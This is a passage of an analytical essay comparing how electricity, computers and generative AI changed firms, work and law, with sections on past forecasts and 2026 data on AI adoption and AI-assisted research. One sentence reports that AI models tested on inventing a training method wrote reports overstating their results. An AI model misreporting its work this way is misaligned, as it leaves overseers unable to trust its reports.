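Laws that restrained the new companies took longer. Under a 1992 Supreme Court decision about mail-order sales, online shops did not have to collect sales tax in states where they had no premises. The Court reversed it only in 2018, 23 years after Amazon began selling books. In 2022, the European Union adopted its main law on "gatekeepers", the dominant platforms such as Google's and Amazon's. California legislators passed a law in 2019 that would have made many app-based drivers employees, but voters exempted those drivers the next year.

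Old laws also affected how far firms could change. Bounfour and colleagues note that strict regulation kept ride-sharing out of Japan. In their 2000 draft, Brynjolfsson and Hitt mention that Toyota and other carmakers planned to build cars to order and deliver them in under two weeks. But most American buyers went on choosing from the cars on a dealer's lot, partly because many states still restrict manufacturers' direct sales to the public. Dealers also like to keep stock, and buyers like to drive away the same day.

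### Objections to the parallel

The economist Robert Gordon argued in 1999 that productivity had risen sharply in the industries that made computers but showed little sign of extra growth in the industries that used them. If so, the 1990s provide poor evidence of a general reorganisation. The study of 527 firms can't settle this, because its data stop in 1994, a year before the surge began. Productivity in retailing and wholesaling improved considerably in the late 1990s, which suggests that Gordon's claim was too strong. But the gains were probably spread less evenly across industries than those of the 1920s. Harberger had already found that American productivity growth in the 1970s and 1980s was uneven in this way.

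The surge also faded after about 2004. Syverson reports that productivity growth then slowed in 27 of 32 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich economies, by an average of 0.9 percentage points a year. He says the J-curve, with firms again making investments that the statistics miss, does not explain the slowdown. Correcting for hidden investment makes the slowdown look larger, at least up to 2018, because statisticians had been missing a lot of this investment before 2004 too. Gordon later argued that digital technology did less for living standards than running water, electricity and cars had. But the 1920s surge also lasted only about ten years, so a short surge doesn't by itself show that computers were different.

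Two cases are too few to establish a general law, and these two are not independent. Economists turned to the history of the dynamo partly because computers puzzled them, and they looked in it for the features they saw around them. They also tend to study technologies that succeeded, which leaves out any that seemed equally promising but never repaid the cost of reorganising. David and Wright worry that writers have proposed so many general-purpose technologies that history may not be long enough to contain them all.

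Nineteenth-century America might be a third case. David points out that its total factor productivity grew slowly from the 1830s to the 1880s despite rapid innovation. But most of the growth in output per hour in those years came from giving each worker more machinery, which is different from learning to organise work around a new machine.

### The dates compared

| | Electricity in American factories | Computers in the American economy |
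|---|---|---|
| Key invention or product | Westinghouse's alternating-current motor, 1892 | Integrated circuit, about 1958 |
| About 5% of the relevant equipment | 1899 | Late 1980s |
| Productivity surge | 1919–1929 | About 1995–2004 |

The second row compares different things, since the factory figure is a share of horsepower and Syverson's computer figure is a share of the value of business equipment. David and Wright reach a similar conclusion using another measure, the services that equipment provides. Computers and other office machines supplied at most 1.5% of these services in 1979 and about 14% in 1990. David and Wright judge that by the late 1980s computerisation had gone about as far in the economy as electrification had in factories around 1900, but they warn that such a match may be a coincidence.

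If we take the dates at face value, computers took roughly thirty years to reach 5%, compared with seven for electric motors. The surge then came less than ten years later for computers and twenty years later for electricity. The total wait was 27 years from the motor and about 37 from the integrated circuit. Counting from the first microprocessor, in 1971, cuts the wait for computers to 24 years, so we can't tell from the dates which technology changed the economy faster.

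The timing of the laws is easier to compare if we count from the founding of the companies that legislators wanted to control. Congress passed its holding company act 23 years after Insull formed Middle West Utilities. The European Union adopted its gatekeeper law 24 years after Google was founded and 28 years after Amazon was.

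## Did people at the time foresee these changes?

Engineers foresaw much of what electric motors would do to the factory floor about twenty-five years before most factories changed. Forecasts about society were less accurate. Several well-informed people expected electricity to break up big factories and crowded cities, but it did neither. Forecasts about computers and management had mixed results. These forecasts are a way to test the claim that nobody can predict how institutions will change, which an author might give as a reason for holding them fixed.

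### The motor on the factory floor

Devine quotes an engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company, who recalled in 1901 that many factories had first bought electric motors because the sellers promised to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60%. The typical saving was at the bottom of that range. Buyers then found other savings that nobody had promised, and these turned out to matter more.

Some engineers foresaw that electric motors would offer more than power savings. At a meeting of electrical engineers in 1895, when motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery, Oberlin Smith said that, given their other advantages, it hardly mattered whether they used more power than shafts. Another speaker predicted that small electric cranes would transform the handling of materials, and doubted that anyone present grasped how much time they would save. By 1912, one writer thought the value of clear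 headroom for cranes was too well known to need comment.

Engineers were slower to accept unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. In the 1890s most advised against it for all but the largest machines, because a motor shared by a group could be much smaller than separate motors combined. This was reasonable advice for anyone trying to save money on motors. By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to drive nearly all large tools eventually, and the engineer G. S. Dunn felt "perfectly confident" that very small machines would soon follow. They did, but it took fifteen years or more.

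Even in 1926, Penney of General Electric thought it was hard to say which system was better without knowing all the operating conditions. This fairly described the choice managers faced at the time.

The new factory layout was therefore no surprise to people who followed the engineering debates. Most manufacturers probably didn't follow them, and Devine thinks the advocates of unit drive were well ahead of ordinary practice. A mill owner in 1895 could also have heard the opposite advice from equally qualified engineers, and would have had no easy way to tell who was right.

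### Factories in the fields

Many writers expected electricity to scatter industry across the countryside. Steam had favoured big factories because a large engine produced power far more cheaply than a small one, but wires could carry cheap power to any workshop with a motor. In *Fields, Factories and Workshops*, the Russian anarchist Kropotkin (1912) argued on these grounds that industry could move to villages, where people would divide their year between workshop and farm. In his preface to that edition, he wrote that events since 1898 had confirmed his forecasts and that electric power had given small industries "a new impulse".

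Kropotkin's own evidence was less encouraging. He cited 1,867 tiny textile workshops in Belgium as a sign of vitality, although there had been 2,293 in 1880. He also argued that small producers usually failed because large firms bought materials and sold goods on better terms, and seldom because those firms had better engines. If he was right, a cheap motor would not remove the main disadvantage of small producers. Kropotkin hoped that cooperatives would get them better terms, so his forecast depended on a social change that electricity could help along but not cause.

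Henry Ford had the money to try something similar. In a 1922 essay he described farming and manufacturing communities along America's rivers, powered by water. He claimed that the rivers could power every wheel and heat every room in the country. By today's standards, that was an overestimate by a factor of about ten, according to Popular Science's *Why hasn’t Henry Ford’s ideal power grid become a reality?* Much of that gap reflects later growth in demand. He made a plainer engineering mistake when he said that streams were "better transmission lines than wires", just as utilities were building long-distance networks.

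Ford eventually opened nineteen "village industries" within sixty miles of his headquarters in Dearborn, Michigan. By 1924 a converted flour mill employed 17 men making screws and carburettor parts, and a larger plant at Northville had 350 making engine valves. Workers could take time off for planting and harvest. The historian Howard Segal found that the plants helped save their communities from decline and that most workers seem to have preferred them to Detroit, according to the University of Maine's *New Segal Book Explores Henry Ford’s “Village Industries”*.

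But Ford never managed to repeat the scheme elsewhere in the country. He said the village plants had lower costs than his main factory, but *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, in Invention & Technology, concludes that they would probably have shown a loss if he had counted unused property and unfinished projects. The plants also depended on the big factories to assemble their parts. The Saline plant operated until 1947, and the Northville plant lasted into the early 1980s, long after the other village plants had closed (The Henry Ford, 2013). Ford had shown that a motor could run a factory in a village, but other manufacturers had little reason to build village factories.

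Electricity did at least as much for the cities. It powered the lifts in tall buildings and the underground trains that brought people to work in them, and long-distance lines carried power from remote areas to growing towns. According to Invention & Technology, the forecasts failed because they assumed that society would adapt to the technology, when people with a stake in cities and large factories were adapting the technology to their own purposes. Some dispersal did happen. Energy researcher Paulina Jaramillo told Popular Science that she thinks Ford's communities became the suburbs, though these grew up close to cities instead of farms.

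### Who would control the network?

Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, made one of the best institutional forecasts in 1925, when he proposed a plan called Giant Power. Huge power stations beside the coal mines in the west of the state would supply the industrial east through high-voltage lines, with branches to farms and small towns. Pinchot wrongly expected this to revive village life and reverse the growth of slums and mass factory labour. But he also warned that as power lines and company finances spread across state borders, a private monopoly, which he called an "evil spider", would escape the control of any state government.

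Congress broke up the holding companies ten years later for much the same reason. Pinchot had the advantage of describing a change already under way, since holding companies such as Samuel Insull's controlled utilities in many states by then. He was less accurate about the remedy. He wanted Pennsylvania to create closely regulated companies to run the new system, with public ownership as the alternative, but the state never carried out the plan, and the federal government took over part of the job.

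The branch lines did not reach many farms either. In *Electrifying the Countryside* (1935), Morris Cooke, who had directed the survey behind Giant Power, partly blamed utilities for charging farmers like small households and overlooking how much power a farm might use at a lower price.

Charles Steinmetz, a General Electric engineer and a socialist, expected a bigger change. According to The Pensive Quill (2016), he thought electrical networks, with proper state regulation, could help turn large capitalist corporations into socialist ones. His biographer Ronald Kline says the argument implied a planned economy, in which technocrats would decide which utilities to connect and when industries should use power. Utilities came to coordinate their networks closely, and many countries later nationalised them. But General Electric remained a private company, and so did most of its American customers.

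### Would computers replace middle managers?

In the 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article "Management in the 1980s", Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that computers and management science would reduce the number of middle managers. They reasoned that middle managers spent much of their time passing information between the top of a company and the people doing the work, and that a computer could do this more cheaply.

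For the next twenty years the opposite happened, and the number of middle managers boomed throughout the 1950s and 1960s. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, Drucker recalls experts of the early 1950s who thought that middle management would have disappeared by 1980, and says that very few predictions have been disproved "so fast and so completely". Leavitt and Whisler, however, had made a more modest claim, and it was about the 1980s.

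Large companies did begin to cut managers in the 1980s. *Middle Management Downsizing* reports that nearly all of America's thousand largest firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, and that many people held computers responsible. But thirty years of research had given inconsistent answers, and some of it indicated that computers increased the number of middle managers. Recessions, takeovers and foreign competition also gave companies reasons to cut staff. The forecast was therefore partly right about what would happen and when, but it may have been wrong about the cause.

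### Would firms give way to markets?

*Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986) predicted that companies would buy more from outside suppliers and make less themselves. An outside supplier can often produce goods more cheaply because it serves many customers. But the buyer has to find suppliers, compare them and guard against being cheated, so coordination is more expensive in a market than inside a firm. Computers reduce coordination costs in both cases, which favors buying because its coordination costs were higher to begin with.

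In an invented example, a company spends $95 making a part and $5 managing the work, for a total of $100. A supplier would charge $85, but finding and supervising the supplier would cost another $20, for a total of $105. If computers halve both coordination costs, making the part costs $97.50 and buying it costs $95. The company should now buy the part, even though production costs have not changed.

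Outsourcing and companies such as Uber fit this forecast well. The growing share of sales going to the largest firms fits it less well, though large firms can also buy a lot from suppliers. *Electronic Markets and Virtual Value Chains on the Information Superhighway*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, includes alliances and electronic hierarchies as well as markets among the new links between companies. Malone and colleagues had allowed for some of this, since they expected firms to keep closer ties with suppliers of complicated, made-to-order products.

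Malone and colleagues also expected competition and law to remove biases in other industries like the one in American Airlines' booking system. That system listed the airline's own flights first until rival airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal regulator, put a stop to it. The European Union's 2022 law on dominant platforms does forbid them to rank their own products above those of rivals, but it came 36 years after the forecast.

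### The forecasts compared

The table grades each forecast on four things. "Device" means which equipment would work and spread, "use" means what people would do with it, "organisation" means how firms and work would be arranged, and "law" covers regulation and public ownership. A dash means the forecaster made no clear prediction. The table omits Penney because he was describing the choices of 1926.

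| Forecast | Device | Use | Organisation | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesmen promising coal savings, 1890s | Right | Partly right | – | – |
| Engineers advising against unit drive, 1890s | Wrong | – | – | – |
| Supporters of electric cranes and unit drive, 1895–1904 | Right | Right | Partly right | – |
| Kropotkin, 1898–1912 | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Steinmetz | Right | – | Wrong | Partly right |
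| Ford, 1922 | Partly right | Right | Wrong | – |
| Pinchot, 1925 | Right | Right | Partly right | Partly right |
| Leavitt and Whisler, 1958 | Right | Right | Partly right | – |
| Malone and colleagues, 1986 | Right | Right | Partly right | Partly right |

Seven of the nine forecasts were right about the device, while none of the seven that dealt with organisation was completely right. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because motors and computers already existed when people made these forecasts. Predicting that a working machine will spread is easier than predicting a kind of company that nobody has yet founded. The grades are also debatable, and the nine forecasts are not a representative sample, because they are ones that historians still discuss.

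### Are devices easier to predict than institutions?

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) provides better evidence by comparing a large set of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts did hardly any better than other people.

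Wise also found that predictions of no change were neither more nor less accurate than predictions of change. Anyone who keeps today's institutions in a scenario because their future is too uncertain is still making a prediction of no change, which Wise's data give no reason to favor.

Forecasts of devices have often been poor too. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. A panel later judged about 45% of these forecasts accurate. The failures included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Muehlhauser (2017) thinks Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90 to 95% to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident, but he notes that many of the forecasts were ambiguous and that no other forecaster from the time is available for comparison. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell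 Us About the Future?*, reports that about 80% of their forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. The accuracy of a forecast may therefore depend as much on its subject as on whether it concerns a device.

A few early analyses were impressively accurate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. In a simple form, his equation is:

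gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Reaching orbit requires a speed of about 8 kilometres per second, ignoring gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres per second, the rocket must start out 7.4 times as heavy as it finishes, which is difficult but possible. At 1 kilometre per second it must start out almost 3,000 times as heavy. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen without building anything.

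Epoch AI's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed relaying radio and telephone signals around the world through three satellites above the equator, about 19 years before it was possible. He was less accurate about how people would run the satellites, since he expected crews to live on board.

Epoch AI, a research group, wants more work of this kind on technologies that advanced AI might develop. A researcher would define one technology precisely, state what the AI can do, and estimate how long the AI would need to develop it. The group points out that such an analysis only has to find a plausible engineering route, which is easier than predicting a date. This approach works well for rockets because the laws of physics stay the same. It would work less well for institutions. Ford's villages, for example, were technically feasible, and most of their workers apparently liked them, but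 hardly anyone copied them.

Social forecasting can succeed, however. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* describes a review that found about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* at least partly right. These included the rise of guerrilla warfare and of a continuous urban region from Boston to Washington. But "at least partly right" is a generous standard, and Wells was an exceptional forecaster.

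### Which forecasts do people remember?

Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to illustrate its argument and that the full record, with all the failures, might look much worse. For example, suppose 40 of 100 forecasts come true. If later writers quote half the successes but only a tenth of the failures, readers will see 20 successes and 6 failures, and will conclude that forecasters are right 77% of the time rather than 40%. A collection of famous blunders has the opposite effect, making forecasters look less accurate than they were.

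The grades also depend heavily on who awards them. Epoch AI thinks the track record of futurists "really doesn't look so bad", while the programmer Dan Luu graded several well-known futurists and gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%. The timing of a review matters too. Drucker was writing during the boom in middle managers, when Leavitt and Whisler's forecast of their decline looked foolish. Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s* called their article "remarkably prescient" long after companies had begun cutting managers.

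Hindsight also makes the correct forecasts easier to find. The 1895 speech about cranes stands out today because cranes did transform factories, and a historian searching the same volume would probably skip speeches that predicted changes that never came. Wise and Albright reduced this problem by grading whole sets of forecasts, including forgotten ones. Someone still had to interpret the vague predictions, which is hard to do fairly once the outcome is known.

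## How fast is AI changing organisations so far?

By late 2026, about half of American employees used AI at work at least occasionally, and about a quarter of American businesses used it. Few businesses said it had changed their staff numbers or how their people worked, though some organisations that AI affected directly had rewritten their rules within months. People using AI, firms paying for it, firms reorganising around it, and rules changing because of it are four separate things. A mill owner who belted an electric motor to the old shafts, for example, had electrified the mill without changing anything else about it.

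### People using AI at work

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of American employees, found in August 2026 that 16% used AI in their jobs daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but was 17% or less in seven of the ten industries.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) tracks the use of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The share of employed American adults under 65 who answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026.

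FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that respondents to the same survey used AI in 6.3% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024. By their own estimates, it saved 2.2% of working hours, up from 1.6%. In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is 53 minutes, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI. About 39% of workers had used AI for work in the previous week, so if they worked average hours, each saved roughly two and a quarter hours.

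If people had used all the time they saved to do more work of the same value, output per hour would have risen by about a third of a percentage point a year since 2024. That gain would be useful but hard to detect in national statistics. The estimate is rough because people are guessing how much time they save, may use some of it for other things, and may use AI to improve their work rather than speed it up.

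### Firms using AI and firms paying for it

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's summary of the Bureau's data, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% the previous November.

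Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Bureau has changed the question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the figure jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions". The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026. According to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, an executive order now requires it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

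*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census data with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks businesses which AI technologies they use.

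| Survey | Who is in it | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | Representative US businesses | Any use in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK businesses with 10 or more employees | Use of at least one AI technology | 35% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | More than 85,000 US businesses on its platform | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025–January 2026 | Executives in four countries | The firm uses AI | 69% |
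| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Ramp's figure is the only one here based on payments, but it covers only Ramp's own customers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports it as "more than half of all businesses", which the data can't support. The figure also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and it may count firms that pay for subscriptions hardly anyone uses.

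Firm size explains much of the remaining gap. Over the six surveys to early October 2026, Willison found that 40.7% of American businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 23% of those with fewer than ten. Because most businesses are tiny and large ones use AI more, the share of firms using AI is much lower than the share of workers those firms employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

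In a Gallup survey, 49% of employees said their organisation had begun integrating AI. Gallup confuses this with the share of organisations when it reports that 49% of them have done so. The employee figure is easier to reach because it counts big employers many times over.

Businesses have recently been good at predicting their own AI adoption. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and adoption was in line with this by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). In late 2025, over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. We can infer little about 2035 from six-month forecasts, but they suggest that ordinary firms have been adopting AI at a steady pace.

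### Have firms reorganised?

AI has not yet changed most organisations, judging by what they and their employees report. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations with AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity and efficiency, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done. Some employees who had seen real changes probably chose a weaker answer than "strongly agree".

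The pattern is similar in Britain. The ONS found that businesses using AI used an average of 1.4 AI technologies in late 2023 and only 1.6 in June 2026. Among businesses using AI that had ten or more employees, 10% said they used it extensively, and 15% said that more than half their staff used it in their daily work. These last two figures come from new questions, and the ONS treats them as early indications. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports a British Chambers of Commerce survey, which found that 86% of small and medium-sized businesses using AI had not changed job roles.

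*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of US firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks they already did.

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–2026, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok sums up the results as "so far, so good". These are probably percentages of the firms that use AI, because in the first round, two years earlier, 5.4% reported a change when only about 5% of all firms were using it. If they were percentages of all firms, the second round would be less reassuring, since the 4.3% reporting a change would be nearly a quarter of the firms using AI.

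Headcount is a crude measure of reorganisation. When the Government Printing Office rearranged its pressroom, for example, a survey of staff numbers might have shown no change. Surveys of existing firms also miss new companies that use AI instead of hiring a support team. In North Carolina's cotton industry, new mills were the quickest to adopt electricity, so new companies are a sensible place to look for firms built around AI.

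Early evidence suggests that deeper use has different effects. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms were more likely to have cut jobs if they used AI in more functions and invested more in adapting their operations to it. After controlling for those two factors, it finds no clear link between individual workers' use of AI and job cuts. This resembles the pattern in the cotton mills, where only complete conversion to electricity was associated with a clear gain. But the link between deeper use and job cuts is only a correlation, and firms that already intended to cut staff may have had more reason to invest in AI.

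Executives expect larger but still modest effects soon. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed predicted that over three years AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, which is less than 0.8% a year. American employees expected AI to raise employment slightly. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so they hadn't seen what AI could do by the end of 2026.

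### Abilities have grown faster than use

The *Remote Labor Index* shows how much AI agents improved in that time. It tests these agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little help, on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds if its result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

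The best score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, while the share of American businesses using AI rose by about two fifths over roughly the same period. An improvement like this can change a firm's calculation quite suddenly. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the attempt costs $50. A client who tries the AI first, and hires the freelancer only if it fails, will on average spend:

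$70 + (1 − AI success rate) × $500

At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first costs about $558, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3% it costs about $364, a saving of 27%. Trying the AI first breaks even at 14%, a rate the best agents passed at some point in the year. All these prices are invented, and if checking the AI's work cost $250, going straight to the freelancer would be cheaper even at a 41.3% success rate.

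A freelance project also suits an AI agent better than most jobs do, because the client has already decided what is needed, written it down and gathered the files. Inside a firm, somebody has to do that work before an agent can start, and many employees spend much of their week on it.

### Inside the AI laboratories

The companies that make AI use it far more heavily than their customers do. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. These companies have the best access to AI, and the history of electrification suggests that firms with unusually good access to a technology change first.

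For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

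METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's old pace was 1 and its new pace is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would have been 1.2 without it. That would mean Anthropic progressed about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI.

These numbers could easily be wrong. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. If the true figure is 1.1, there is little speed-up to explain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

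AI that speeds up research may still be unable to do it without people. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. These results are compatible with faster research if AI is now very useful to researchers who choose the questions and check the answers, but much weaker when it has to do the whole job.

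### The effect on national output

AI has already raised American output, but largely because companies are spending so much to build it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that data centre construction had raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the effect of the stock market boom.

The first figure is small for such a large investment boom because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that goes on imported chips and equipment, the project directly adds $3 billion to GDP. Most actual AI investment spending also goes on imports. The figure is also weak evidence of whether AI is useful. Building a power station in 1910 similarly added to output before any factory had rearranged its machines. Furman calls the signs of productivity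 gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

On the J-curve account, measured productivity might fall at first while firms reorganise. The firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed show little sign of this, as 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on sales per employee over the past three years. Since most firms use AI in only a few functions, it is more likely that these firms have hardly begun to reorganise than that costs and benefits are cancelling out.

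### Rules that changed within months

Academic publishing has changed faster than most firms. Researchers use arXiv, a free online server, to share papers before journals have reviewed them. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more papers with little in them. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) presents the cap as a stopgap in response to AI.

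The cap did not reduce total submissions, which rose another 4% in October to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A per-person limit mainly affects the most prolific authors and doesn't restrict the many people who each submit one or two papers. Submissions might have risen faster without the cap, but one month of data is not enough to tell.

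The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, went further for its 2027 meeting. Authors may submit at most five papers each, which appear publicly under their names, and every paper must come with a video of an author explaining it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Reviewers could once assume that anyone who wrote a difficult proof understood it, and the video is meant to test this.

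STOC's two previous meetings each drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665, even with the limit of five.

Both organisations could act quickly because a small group controls the rules and can change them without a legislative vote. City councils bound by long electricity franchises did not have this freedom. AI also affected the conference and the server where they were most vulnerable, because both had relied on the time it takes to write a paper to keep numbers manageable without an enforced limit.

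Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes a test for whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies. It probably is if labour markets, education and law adapt within years. If AI overwhelms them within months, a sharper break becomes more likely. Academic publishing fits neither case neatly. The pressure built over about two years and the new rules came within months, but submissions kept growing. The underlying arrangements also survived, since researchers still put their names to papers and conference committees still choose among them.

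### The three technologies compared

The table counts years from the first commercial use of each technology. It dates electricity from 1882, when Edison's Pearl Street station opened; computers from 1951, when the Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC; and generative AI from November 2022, when ChatGPT launched.

| Years until | Electricity | Computers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use | 37 (half of factory horsepower, 1919) | 46 (about half of American workers, 1997) | Under 4 (half of American employees, at least a few times a year, 2026) |
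| Widespread reorganisation | About 40 (unit drive, 1920s) | About 40 (large American firms, early 1990s) | **No entry yet** |
| Productivity surge | 37 (1919) | 44 (1995) | **No entry yet** |
| Major new law | 25 (Wisconsin's utility law, 1907); 53 (federal holding company act, 1935) | 45 (US law on websites' liability, 1996); 71 (EU gatekeeper law, 2022) | 2 (EU AI Act, 2024) |

The first row overstates AI's progress relative to electricity's. Horsepower measures how much of the work electricity did, while the AI figure counts anyone who uses it occasionally. If wide use meant weekly use by half of employees, AI would have no entry in that row either. The nearest equivalent to horsepower is the share of working hours in which Americans use AI, which is 6.3%. Electric motors supplied 5% of factory horsepower in about 1900, roughly 17 years after Pearl Street opened. AI reached a similar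 share in under four years, helped by the computers and phones that people already had.

The last row also needs care, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, so legislators were not reacting only to the technology in the table. A different starting date would change the whole column. Banks were using neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI, to catch credit card fraud in the early 1990s. If we count from then, AI took more than thirty years to reach half of American employees, almost as long as electricity took to supply half of factory horsepower.

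## Where does the comparison between AI and electricity fail?

AI has spread faster than electric motors did, but few firms have reorganised around it so far. Several prominent writers expect that to take decades, because it took factories decades to reorganise around electricity. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A general-purpose technology has most of its effect only after firms and other institutions reorganise around it.
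2. Reorganisation takes decades.
3. AI is a general-purpose technology.
4. So most of AI's effects will take decades to arrive.

The second premise is the weakest, because only some of the reasons factories reorganised slowly apply to AI, and AI may be able to do part of the reorganising itself.

### How well do the premises hold up?

Factory records and studies of computers both support the first premise, but only for productivity. Harm can come sooner, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital to reorganise first.

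Writers who rely on the second premise disagree about how long electricity took. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and the best-known defender of the argument, says it took forty years in his 2026 conference speech *What will be left for us to work on?*. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, gives nearly half a century, counting from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s. According to an MIT Sloan article, two or three decades passed before the redesign of factories showed up in productivity figures.

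The cause of the delay matters more than its exact length. Some engineers understood the new factory layout long before most factories adopted it, but scarce power, unsuitable machines and old buildings caused most of the delay. Even if an adviser had explained unit drive to every mill owner in 1900, many would still have lacked cheap electricity. An AI that could design better organisations would therefore have removed only a small part of the delay. Such an AI might have helped more with the adoption of computers, because firms had to work out for themselves how to use an all-purpose machine.

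The third premise is true by the usual definition of a general-purpose technology. But AI could meet that definition and still do things that no earlier general-purpose technology could. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI will go on behaving like past technologies. That is correct, though it does not settle whether AI will eventually behave differently.

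### The case that AI is normal

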